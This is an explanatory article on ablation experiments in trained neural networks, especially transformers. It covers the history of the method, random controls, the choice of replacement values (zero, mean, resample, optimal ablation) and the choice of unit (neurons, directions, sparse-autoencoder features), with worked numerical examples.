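# Ablation in trained neural networks: removing parts and capabilities to find what produces a behaviour

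## What it means to ablate part of a trained network

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network, without retraining it, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The term comes from surgery and physiology, where ablating tissue means cutting it away or destroying it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on testing explanations of neural networks, compares ablation to brain research in which neuroscientists damage a region and, if a deficit follows, assume that the region was involved in producing the lost behaviour. Unlike surgeons, network researchers can specify the damage exactly, undo it immediately, and try many different ablations on the same network.

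Researchers need methods like ablation because nobody wrote the rules a large language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. Most of the networks they study are transformers, so this section first describes the parts of a transformer.

### The parts of a transformer

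A transformer language model takes in a text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand entries, and this vector is the starting state of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every later part reads from and adds to. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). In slightly simplified notation, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and adjusting the inner parts of language models, write the work of layer $l$ as

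$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_l + \text{attention}(x_l)$$

$$x_{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $x_l$ is the stream as it enters the layer. (The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step.)

The attention block consists of several parallel attention heads, and it is the only place where information moves between token positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head could move the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet".

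The MLP block handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Each number the function outputs is the activation of one neuron. A neuron therefore has one set of weights that determines which patterns in the stream activate it and another that determines what it adds to the stream when active.

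After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. The software running the model usually converts them to probabilities before choosing the next token.

The plus signs in the equations make ablation practical. Take one term away and the rest of the sum is still there, so the network runs on with a hole in it. The logits are a sum too. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, write them as

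$$\text{logits} = \sum_j w_j \,(U \cdot C_j)$$

where $C_j$ is the normalised output of component $j$ (one attention head or one whole MLP block), $U$ is the matrix that turns vectors into scores, and every $w_j$ equals 1 in the intact model. Setting $w_j$ to 0 in this formula deletes the component's direct contribution and nothing else. Ablating the component inside the running network does more, because every later component now reads a different stream and produces a different output. The measured effect mixes the two. (It also depends on what the experimenter puts in the gap: zero is the simplest choice, an average over many inputs is another.)

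### Ablation and retraining

Machine-learning papers often use the term "ablation study" for a different kind of experiment. An engineer trains a system with and without a new module and reports that the score is lower without it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), a study of object-detection networks, observes that such experiments are often used to justify a design choice after the fact, and contrasts them with an approach from neuroscience that uses ablation to understand the model. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, had already complained that, unlike ablation in neuroscience, the ablation studies of their day altered a network's layers or its implementation.

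Ablating part of a trained network shows whether that network relies on the part. The result can differ from that of retraining without the part, which shows whether a model can learn to perform as well without it. Suppose an engineer trains a model without the attention block in layer 5 and it scores 80%, the same as the full model. Switching off that block in the full model, however, lowers the score to 40%. This can happen because the full model learned to use the block, even though a model trained without it can reach the same score another way. The reverse can also happen if a part matters early in training but is no longer used by the end.

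Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) caution in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* that the losses they measure estimate how sensitive a model is to removal, and that a smaller model retrained from what remains might do far better. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments that damage two image-recognition networks and then retrain them to see how much they recover. This is a fair test of robustness, but retraining changes the weights, so the result is no longer the network whose workings were in question.

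### Where the idea and the word come from

The brain research behind the analogy left open whether the location or the amount of damage does the harm, and the same question arises when ablating a network. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent years cutting pieces out of rats' brains and testing what the rats could still learn and remember. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a textbook account, he drew two principles from this work. Equipotentiality holds that an intact part of the brain can take over memory functions lost with another part. Mass action holds that performance on a complex function falls in proportion to the extent of the injury. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley acknowledged that the effect of damage varied by function. Some functions were either kept or lost depending on a single area, while others declined with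 the amount of tissue lost. Thomas (1970) re-examined Lashley's retention data in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality* and found that damage to the parietal cortex caused deficits more or less regardless of the total size of the lesion. He judged the support for both principles questionable.

Rosenblatt (1958) described the perceptron, one of the first artificial networks that could learn. He predicted that removing part of its association system would barely affect any single discrimination and would instead begin to appear as "a general deficit in all learned associations". This prediction is more or less the principle of mass action applied to an artificial network.

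The term "ablation" in AI is usually credited to Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, in a tutorial on speech understanding given at a 1974 symposium and printed in 1975. Engineers had built the parts of speech systems by hand but could not tell how much each part contributed to the whole, so Newell proposed removing parts to find out. He added that the system must degrade gracefully, since one that collapses whenever anything is missing reveals little about the missing part. Writers on AI method were crediting him with the term by the 1980s, so the attribution looks sound for the word's arrival in AI. However, biologists already used the word, and Rosenblatt had the idea of removing parts of neural networks in 1958. Newell's systems were also hand-built rather than trained. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice came closer to current practice in 1991, when they damaged small trained networks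 and got errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) presents its own lesions of language models as a continuation of that work.

### Behaviour and capability

A behaviour is something a model observably does on a defined set of inputs, scored by a stated metric. A capability is an ability, such as arithmetic or grammatical agreement, that researchers infer from success across a family of tasks. Ablation experiments measure behaviours, so a claim about a capability requires inferring it from those measurements, which is easy to do without noticing.

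Ablation can give different results on two tests of what most people would call one capability. Keng and Sun tested how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, handled medical jargon. The model scored 76.1% when picking the right definition of a medical term from five options, and 58.8% when judging whether a term in a clinical note was jargon at all. Keng and Sun ranked the model's components by how accurately each one's direct contribution alone would answer a test, then removed them in order, starting with the highest ranked. On the definition test, accuracy fell to chance (20%) by the time twenty components were gone, while removing random components lowered it much more slowly. On the other test, both kinds of removal produced the same shallow decline.

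Keng and Sun infer that choosing definitions depends on a few specialised components, while spotting jargon depends on many. They may well be right, but the jargon-spotting score started less than nine points above the chance level of 50%, which left little room for the curves to separate. Either way, a researcher who ran only the definition test and claimed to have located "jargon comprehension" would have overstated the result.

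### The basic experiment and its control

The simplest ablation experiment needs a behaviour, a metric and a unit to remove, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. The researcher scores the intact model, disables the unit, and scores the model again on the same inputs. The researcher then repeats the experiment with an equal number of randomly chosen units of the same kind, though people are tempted to skip this step.

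An example with invented numbers shows why. A model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The behaviour is subject-verb agreement on 1,000 openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", and the metric is how often the logit for the correct verb ("are") exceeds that for the wrong one ("is"). Guessing would score 50%, and the intact model scores 95%. A researcher notices that eight heads in layers 5 to 8 give most of their attention weight to the subject noun. When she zeroes their outputs, accuracy drops to 71%. The model has lost more than half of its margin over guessing, but this result alone doesn't justify calling these the agreement heads.

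Now the control. The researcher draws eight heads at random from the other forty in the same layers, zeroes them, scores the model, restores them, and repeats this with twenty different draws. Accuracy averages 73%, and in seven of the twenty draws it is 71% or lower. If the chosen heads were just one more random draw, the probability of a result at least this bad would be about (7 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.38. So the experiment gives no reason to single them out: losing almost any eight heads in those layers does about this much damage. They might still carry the agreement signal, but showing it would take a different experiment. Had the random draws averaged 93%, with none below 90%, the same 71% would have been respectable evidence. (Even then the probability would be 1/21, just under 0.05, because twenty draws cannot yield a smaller figure. More draws are usually worth the computing time.)

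Controls in real experiments are harder to interpret. Borobia and colleagues worked with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model in which 6 of the 24 layers use standard attention and the other 18 use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. They disabled the 6 standard layers by passing each layer's input straight through, which also removes the layer's MLP block. Mean accuracy over five benchmarks fell from about .48 to .210. Removing 6 random layers gave .206. Both scores are at the floor, so their similarity cannot be used to conclude that the standard attention layers are no more important than the others. Three of the five benchmarks offer four options per question, so guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, and accuracy on a fourth, a set of maths problems, had already fallen to zero with the attention layers off.

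Borobia and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting running text and has no upper limit. The intact model's perplexity was 7.6. Removing the attention layers raised it to 625, and removing 6 random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five draws. That average comes almost entirely from one draw, which included layer 0, the first layer, and gave 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, so without the outlier, removing the attention layers did more damage than removing random ones. Borobia and colleagues do warn about the variance, but the underlying problem is that layer 0 uses linear attention, so the targeted set could never have included it. Their control matched the number of layers removed but not their depth, which raises Lashley's question about place and amount again.

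Even when a unit passes a good control, the result is fairly limited evidence of what the unit does. *Causal Abstraction* represents an ablation study as a causal model with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the unit is disabled. This causal model doesn't describe what the unit computes when it is not disabled. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* similarly treats the pattern of errors after a lesion as the result of a stress test, which need not reveal the component's normal function.

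### Three ways to simplify the problem

Removing a part is one way to make a large model small enough to reason about. The experimenter knows exactly what was removed and has to find out which behaviours were lost as a result.

Another way is to remove a capability. Researchers choose an ability, then either filter out the training data that teaches it or train the finished model further until it fails tests of it. They then know what the model can no longer do, at least on those tests, but not which parts of the network produced the ability. The weights also differ from those of the original model, so this is not ablation in the strict sense.

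The remaining option is to study a simpler system from the start, either a small architecture or a network trained on one narrow task, where testing every part is practical. Borobia and colleagues kept to models under a billion parameters for this reason. They tested one of them, Falcon-H1-0.5B, under 84 conditions on a single graphics processor, which included separately removing each of the two sequence-processing components in each of its 36 layers. They caution that the ratios they found may not hold at 3 or 7 billion parameters, since larger models may distribute the work differently.

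## What to put in place of the removed part

Ablating part of a transformer, such as an attention head, always means replacing its output with another value, because later layers still read a full-width vector at each token position and compute with whatever numbers it holds. The damage therefore depends on the replacement as well as on the part removed. Replacing the output with zero may give later layers a sum unlike any they processed in training. Zero seems a natural choice because the residual stream is a sum and a zero removes one term, but training fitted the later layers to sums that included that term.

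### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Let $A(x)$ be the unit's value on input $x$, $M(x)$ the intact model's output, and $M(x,a)$ the output when the experimenter fixes the unit's value at $a$ and lets everything after it recompute. The main substitutes are then:

$$\text{zero:}\quad M(x,\,0)$$

$$\text{mean:}\quad M(x,\,\bar a), \qquad \bar a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$$

$$\text{resample:}\quad M(x,\,A(X')), \qquad X' \text{ independent of } x$$

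$$\text{optimal:}\quad M(x,\,a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random inputs from a reference set, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far the ablated output is from the intact output. Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of the four in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

Each replacement measures something different. Zero ablation shows how the model would perform without any contribution from the unit, which is useful to an engineer who wants to delete it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, distinguishes this precisely from mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average over the reference set and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation and so measures how much the behaviour depends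 on the unit's response to differences between inputs.

The choice of reference set affects what an ablation tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the set and keep whatever is constant across it. If every prompt in the set is an English sentence about two people, a head that indicates the text is in English still does so after mean ablation. This is useful for studying how the model picks between the two names, but it can mislead someone into concluding that the head does nothing.

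Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its value on a randomly chosen input, to show what happens when the unit supplies a real value from the wrong input. It is a random form of activation patching, in which the experimenter chooses the other input. Counterfactual ablation is a more careful form that takes the value from a nearly identical prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson class this as a partial ablation, because the two prompts share most of their words and the replacement activation can still carry useful information about the original prompt. Optimal ablation measures the least damage possible once the unit carries no information about the input.

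### A worked example

Suppose a unit outputs 6 on prompts whose right answer is "yes" and 4 on prompts whose right answer is "no". The rest of the model subtracts 5 to get a yes-score $s$ of +1 or −1. It then converts this score to a probability of "yes", $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The logistic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that always gives "yes" and "no" equal probability has a loss of 0.693.

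| What the rest of the model receives | Loss, equal numbers of "yes" and "no" | Loss, three "yes" to one "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own output | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Zero | 2.507 | 3.757 |
| The mean (5, then 5.5) | 0.693 | 0.599 |
| The output on a random prompt | 0.813 | 0.688 |
| The best constant (5, then about 6.10) | 0.693 | 0.562 |

On the balanced prompts, zero ablation fixes the score at −5, so the model gives "no" a probability of more than 99% on every prompt, including the half where the answer is "yes". Mean ablation fixes the score at 0, so the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, as it should when it has no information. Resampling draws from a prompt with the opposite answer half the time, and the model is then fairly confident in the wrong answer.

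Removing the unit's information raises the loss by 0.380, from 0.313 to 0.693. Setting the unit to zero raises it by 2.194, so over four-fifths of that increase comes from using zero as the replacement value.

With three "yes" prompts to one "no", a model with no information beyond these proportions should give "yes" a probability of 75%. This requires a score of $\ln 3$, about 1.10, and therefore a constant of 6.10. The mean gives a score of 0.5 and a probability of only 62%. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the model is linear in the unit's value and the loss is squared error. Neither condition holds here or in most of a transformer. The best constant in this case is higher than any value the unit produces, so the least harmful substitute can be one that the rest of the model never normally receives.

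### Damage from unfamiliar values

*Circuit Breaking*, a 2023 paper on removing unwanted behaviours from models, warned that zero can be a highly unusual value and so act as a strong signal itself. It preferred the mean as the best general guess at the withheld value, but acknowledged that the mean might be abnormal too.

Li and Janson divide the harm into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the unit's value conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. This can make the model treat the input as a different one, even when the substitute is an ordinary value, as with the resampled unit above. The false information can also conflict with the model's other activations, causing later layers to produce values that never arose in training, which is what people usually mean by out-of-distribution damage.

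A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Some versions add "register" tokens, which don't correspond to any patch and hold information about the whole image. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) zeroed the four registers of a small DINOv3 model after every block. Accuracy at sorting images into 1,000 classes fell from 62.0% to 25.4%, which would normally count as proof that the registers matter a lot.

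They then tried three other substitutes: the registers' average values (62.1% accuracy), random noise with the same mean and variance (62.0%), and registers from other images (62.0%). The model needs something register-like in those positions, but for this task it doesn't need the input image's own registers.

Mean ablation can detect a token that matters. When Parodi and colleagues also replaced the token that summarises the image for classification with its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered performance by at most a point in the small models, so zeros are not harmful everywhere. All their tests used features from a frozen network, and a model fine-tuned for another purpose might use its registers differently.

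Li and Janson argue that almost no intervention on an internal unit can keep activations within their normal range. The neurons in a layer are so closely related that the rest nearly determine the value of any one of them, so changing just one almost always creates a combination the model has never had. This matters only if the new combination disrupts later computation. A network trained with dropout, which zeroes random units during training, would cope better with zeros, so ablating its units would give a cleaner measurement. But dropout also encourages the network to spread its work redundantly over many units, which would make it harder to isolate the parts that produce a behaviour.

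### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the unit. They score the ablated model by how closely its outputs match the intact model's, change only the unit's value, and require the substitute to be statistically independent of the input. They call any method that meets the last condition total ablation. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, but adding noise to the unit's original value does not, because the result still depends partly on that value.

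Optimal ablation uses whichever substitute gives the lowest loss among those that convey nothing about the input. If two such substitutes do different amounts of harm, the extra harm from the worse one can't be due to lost information. The substitute can always be a constant, because the expected loss from a random substitute is an average over the constants it might turn out to be, and an average is never lower than the lowest value in it. Optimal ablation therefore never shows more damage than any other total ablation.

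No formula gives the constant for a real network, so it is learned by gradient descent on small batches of prompts. The constant starts at the unit's mean on the task, and the model's weights stay frozen.

The main test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If the constants used in optimal ablation convey nothing about the prompt, most of the damage under the other methods came from spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components more like counterfactual ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation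 and 0.825 for mean ablation).

Li and Janson next applied the method to circuits, small subsets of a model's units and connections that supposedly carry out one behaviour. Testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it, so substitute values fill most of the network. They searched for the best circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. With optimal constants outside the circuit, the loss was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. Counterfactual values did worse than optimal constants even though they give the model more information about the prompt, which is good evidence of spoofing.

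Li and Janson also offer a weaker argument for optimal ablation, based on a circuit that other researchers had traced by hand for this task. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-traced one, while under the other methods even circuits smaller than the hand-traced one had losses 84 to 85% lower. This argument is weaker because it assumes that the hand-traced circuit was nearly right.

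The work on factual recall used GPT-2-XL, a larger model of the same family, and a method called causal tracing. The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", corrupts the tokens that name the subject, then restores the original value of one part at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. The original method corrupts the subject with random noise. Li and Janson instead replace the subject with a trained constant, which their slides illustrate as a generic country in place of France.

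The constant lowered the average probability of the correct word from 30.6% in the intact model to 8.7%, while noise lowered it to 12.3%. The constant also concentrated the recovery in fewer places. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

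A sharper map of where GPT-2-XL stores facts is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody has an independent record to check it against. It also doesn't follow that someone editing the model should change the weights where the map peaks. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on reading and editing transformers, cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing results explain a fraction of a percent of the variation in whether an edit succeeds.

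Another objection is that the trained constant, though it carries no information about the particular input, can carry a lot about the task. In the worked example, 6.10 encodes the fact that three prompts in four are "yes". Training hundreds of such constants together, as the circuit experiments do, might push the model towards good answers by a route it doesn't normally use. Li and Janson concede that this could happen, though they think a model is unlikely to hold many dormant mechanisms for a complex task.

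### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suggested a constant that takes less compute to find. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin, on the theory that a neuron has a default value and departs from it when it detects something. In the worked example with three "yes" prompts to one "no", that midpoint is 6 and the loss is 0.563, almost the best possible. With balanced prompts, two bins tie for fullest, and using either midpoint gives a loss of 0.813, which is worse than using the mean.

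Pochinkov and colleagues ablated random sets of neurons inside the attention blocks of four models. With half of these neurons ablated, Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 51.3% of the time under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation, compared with 60.1% before ablation. In a vision transformer, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, peak ablation did slightly better than the other two with half the neurons ablated and clearly worse with 90% ablated. Resampling usually did by far the most damage, but they took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so the result is weak evidence about resampling from ordinary prompts.

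### Comparisons on newer models

Most of these 2024 results come from models that were already old at the time, and the choice between zero and mean has mattered less in several newer ones. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a gap well within the spread between runs. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two methods across six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. When they ablated sets of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons.

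*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests why. In its Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the results of zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or above, and the mean activations were about a ten-thousandth or less. Replacing a value with 0.0001 is practically the same experiment as replacing it with 0, so one result doesn't independently confirm the other. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations often differ significantly from zero. The choice therefore made the most difference in GPT-2, the model behind much of the 2024 evidence. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* also found that replacing weights with their overall mean did almost exactly the same damage as zeroing them, because that mean was tiny.

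When the methods disagree, they can point to different heads. An independent researcher working with Gemma-2-2B recently looked for the head in layer 12 that drives a particular feature, a direction found by a learned decomposition of the model's activations. The feature was active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head reported, but mean-ablating head 3 raised the activation by 7%. Zeroing head 2 had almost no effect, but mean-ablating it raised the activation by 14%, the largest change under that method. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that head 3 drives the feature, while mean ablation gave no evidence that any head does. The test covered one layer of one model and didn't include resampling.

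*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because the mean-ablation variants that were practical to run barely distinguished one group of heads from another. That is a poor reason on its own, because the groups may really differ little in the information they carry, and zeros can create artificial differences. The paper does limit its conclusion accordingly, treating a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

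### Whether a clear question settles the choice

Some interpretability researchers hold that any sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation. The register experiment supports this view. Zero ablation tests whether the model can run without registers, while mean ablation tests whether it uses what the registers hold about a given image, and the answers differ. In the worked example, the unit supplies an average of 5 that the rest of the model subtracts. An engineer planning to delete the unit needs to know about that offset, but a researcher studying what the unit conveys about the prompt should leave the offset in place.

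Some apparent choices are mistakes. An attention block computes its heads separately, then multiplies their joined outputs by a matrix that mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined a natural way of coding a head ablation, which zeroes a slice of the block's output after this mixing. This removes a bit of every head, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single head. On a copying task, its results had a correlation of 0.057 with those from zeroing each head before the mixing, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

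Even a clear question leaves some choices open. Li and Janson state theirs about as explicitly as anyone, but they still had to decide whether to compare the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's outputs or with the correct answers. In the unbalanced worked example, the best constant is 6.10 when judged against the correct answers and about 5.47 when judged against the intact model's probabilities, which are less confident. Li and Janson trained separate constants for different token positions when ablating single components, but one constant for all positions when testing circuits. They did not ablate the first position, since it holds the same padding token in every prompt. They also used one constant per component rather than one per connection, reasoning that more constants might add computing power to the model. These decisions are sensible, but they don't follow from the question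 of how well the model could do without a component. Li and Janson accept that it may be impossible to prove that any one measure of importance is canonical.

A clear question narrows the choice of replacement but doesn't always leave only one. An experimenter can repeat the measurement with each remaining option and see whether the conclusion changes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for heads that compensate when others fail, compared zeros, means, resampled values and random noise in GPT-2 small. It drew each random replacement once per head and reused it in every condition, so that differences between conditions could not come from the draw. The score for ranking heads by ablating them one at a time ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means. The paper's own method compares a head's effect before and after other heads are removed, and its ranking stayed stable under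 all four replacements.

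## What counts as a part: heads, neurons, directions and features

An ablation experiment can find only the kind of part it removes. A researcher who switches off attention heads one at a time gets a ranking of heads, even if the behaviour depends on something spread across ten heads or on a small part of what one head writes to the residual stream. Researchers therefore have to choose a unit before they run the experiment. In GPT-2 small, the options include 144 attention heads, 36,864 neurons (3,072 in each MLP block), infinitely many directions (lines in the space of activations) and, at the finest grain, about 124 million individual weights.

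### Neurons

The neuron is the obvious unit below the component, because an MLP block applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. People studying image classifiers long focused especially on selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others, assuming that these were the important ones.

Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test the assumption in three kinds of image classifier. Selective and unselective units mattered about equally. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more selective units tended to matter less (the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428). Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

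"Importance" here meant the effect on overall accuracy, which can hide a large effect on one class. With 1,000 classes, removing a neuron that one class depends on completely can lower overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a weak correlation (about 0.22 in size) when importance is measured as the largest drop in accuracy for any single class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant. As a control, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, randomly rotated the axes to get the same number of arbitrary directions and ablated those. Real units were more specialised towards particular classes, though the difference in effect on overall accuracy was small.

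Redundancy muddies these results further. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that removing one unit can mislead when other units do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that removing many units together made selectivity look mildly beneficial. It also describes networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained with a penalty on selectivity, which showed that a network doesn't need selective units. That is a finding about what a network can learn, though, and it leaves open what selective units do in a network that has them. (Researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how interpretable single neurons are, a dispute that belongs to a later section.)

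### Removing a direction

Perhaps the neuron is simply the wrong unit. To remove a direction, the researcher picks a vector $r$ of length 1 and subtracts from the activation $x$ whatever part of it lies along $r$:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

The dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how much of $x$ points along $r$. The subtraction reduces it to zero and leaves the part of $x$ at right angles to $r$ unchanged. Zeroing a single neuron is the special case in which $r$ points along that neuron's axis.

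For example, a layer might have two neurons and two functions that depend on it. Function A uses the activation's component along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and function B uses its component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). On some input, the neurons' values are 10 and 5.

| What the researcher removes | Activation afterwards | A reads | B reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10, 5) | 10 | 5 |
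| Neuron 1 | (0, 5) | 4 | −3 |
| Neuron 2 | (10, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| The direction (0.6, 0.8) | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

Ablating either neuron disturbs both functions, so a researcher who tried only neurons would conclude that A and B share a mechanism. Ablating the rotated direction removes A's signal without changing B's. The formula sets the reading along $r$ to zero. Adding back $r$ times the average reading over many inputs gives mean ablation instead.

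### Superposition and learned features

The example works out neatly because it has as many neurons as functions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so that features must share neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe the features as nearly orthogonal directions, and point out that a single neuron may then activate for several unrelated concepts. A network can get away with this if only a few features are active at a time, because the overlaps then rarely matter. (A later section covers the toy networks in which researchers have demonstrated it.)

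Superposition makes the effect of ablating a single neuron hard to interpret. The neuron contributes to many features, so the damage may come from disrupting a feature the researcher wasn't considering. Each feature is also spread across many neurons, so the feature of interest can survive almost intact, making the neuron look irrelevant.

Removing directions helps only partly when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional layer might represent three features, with their directions 120 degrees apart. No rotation can give each feature its own axis. If a researcher removes the first feature's direction on an input where only the second feature is active, the reading along the second falls by a quarter. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, so removing one affects each of the others less, though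 there are also many more features to affect.

A sparse autoencoder offers a way around this. It is a separate network, trained on the activations of a frozen model, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Each $f_j$ is a feature's direction, and $a_j$ is the autoencoder's estimate of how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on most inputs. To ablate feature $j$, the researcher subtracts $a_j f_j$ from $x$. Direction ablation would use $f_j \cdot x$ in place of $a_j$. In the three-feature example, an accurate autoencoder gives the first feature an activity of zero whenever only the second is active, so ablating the first then changes nothing. The sum only approximates $x$, so a researcher who runs the model on the reconstruction has also removed whatever the dictionary missed, and should add that remainder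 back before attributing a change in behaviour to any one feature. The existence of a dictionary entry also doesn't show that the model uses it as a unit.

### Functions that separate only after a change of axes

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned the choice of axes into a graded test. They multiply a layer's activation vector $h$ by a square matrix $Q$ and cut the result into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. To ablate A they set its block to zero and multiply by $Q^{-1}$ to return to the original axes:

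$$h' = Q^{-1} P_A\, Q\, h$$

where $P_A$ zeroes A's block. The test has three grades because $Q$ can come from three families, each of which contains the one before.

A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes and keeps them at right angles, as in the two-neuron table. An invertible matrix can also tilt the axes towards one another. If function B in the table had read only neuron 1, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) would have reduced its reading from 10 to 4. With tilted axes, the ablation can instead change only neuron 2, from 5 to −7.5, which brings A's reading to zero and leaves B's at 10. This shifts the activation further and may give neuron 2 a value it never otherwise takes, so Saha and colleagues limit how unevenly the matrix may stretch the space.

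They count two functions as separate if ablating A's block harms A and spares B, and ablating B's block does the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. The score is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big)$$

where $s_A$ is the accuracy that task A loses when A's own block goes, $c_A$ is what it loses when B's block goes, and likewise for B. One set of networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue, and got 87.2% right on both. Ablating the motion block left 50.8% on motion, which is guessing, and 83.6% on colour. Ablating the colour block left 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The smaller intended loss is 0.314 and the larger collateral loss 0.036, which gives a score of about 0.28. Only invertible matrices achieved this. Permutations and rotations scored near zero for every block size that Saha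 and colleagues tried.

Saha and colleagues' main result comes from recurrent networks of 256 units, which process their input step by step, trained on eleven small cognitive tasks at once. They compared two tasks that share no computation, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the softplus activation function, whose outputs are never negative, the score was 0.59 when they removed whole neurons, 0.73 with orthogonal matrices and 0.70 with invertible ones. In networks with tanh, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, removing neurons scored 0.00. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised this only to 0.08, while orthogonal matrices reached 0.37 and invertible ones 0.47. A researcher who removed only neurons would have wrongly concluded that the tanh networks were unspecialised for these two tasks.

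Every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so the best score over invertible matrices must be at least as high as the best score over orthogonal ones. In the softplus networks, the search found a lower score for invertible matrices, so it evidently misses the optimum sometimes, which makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one.

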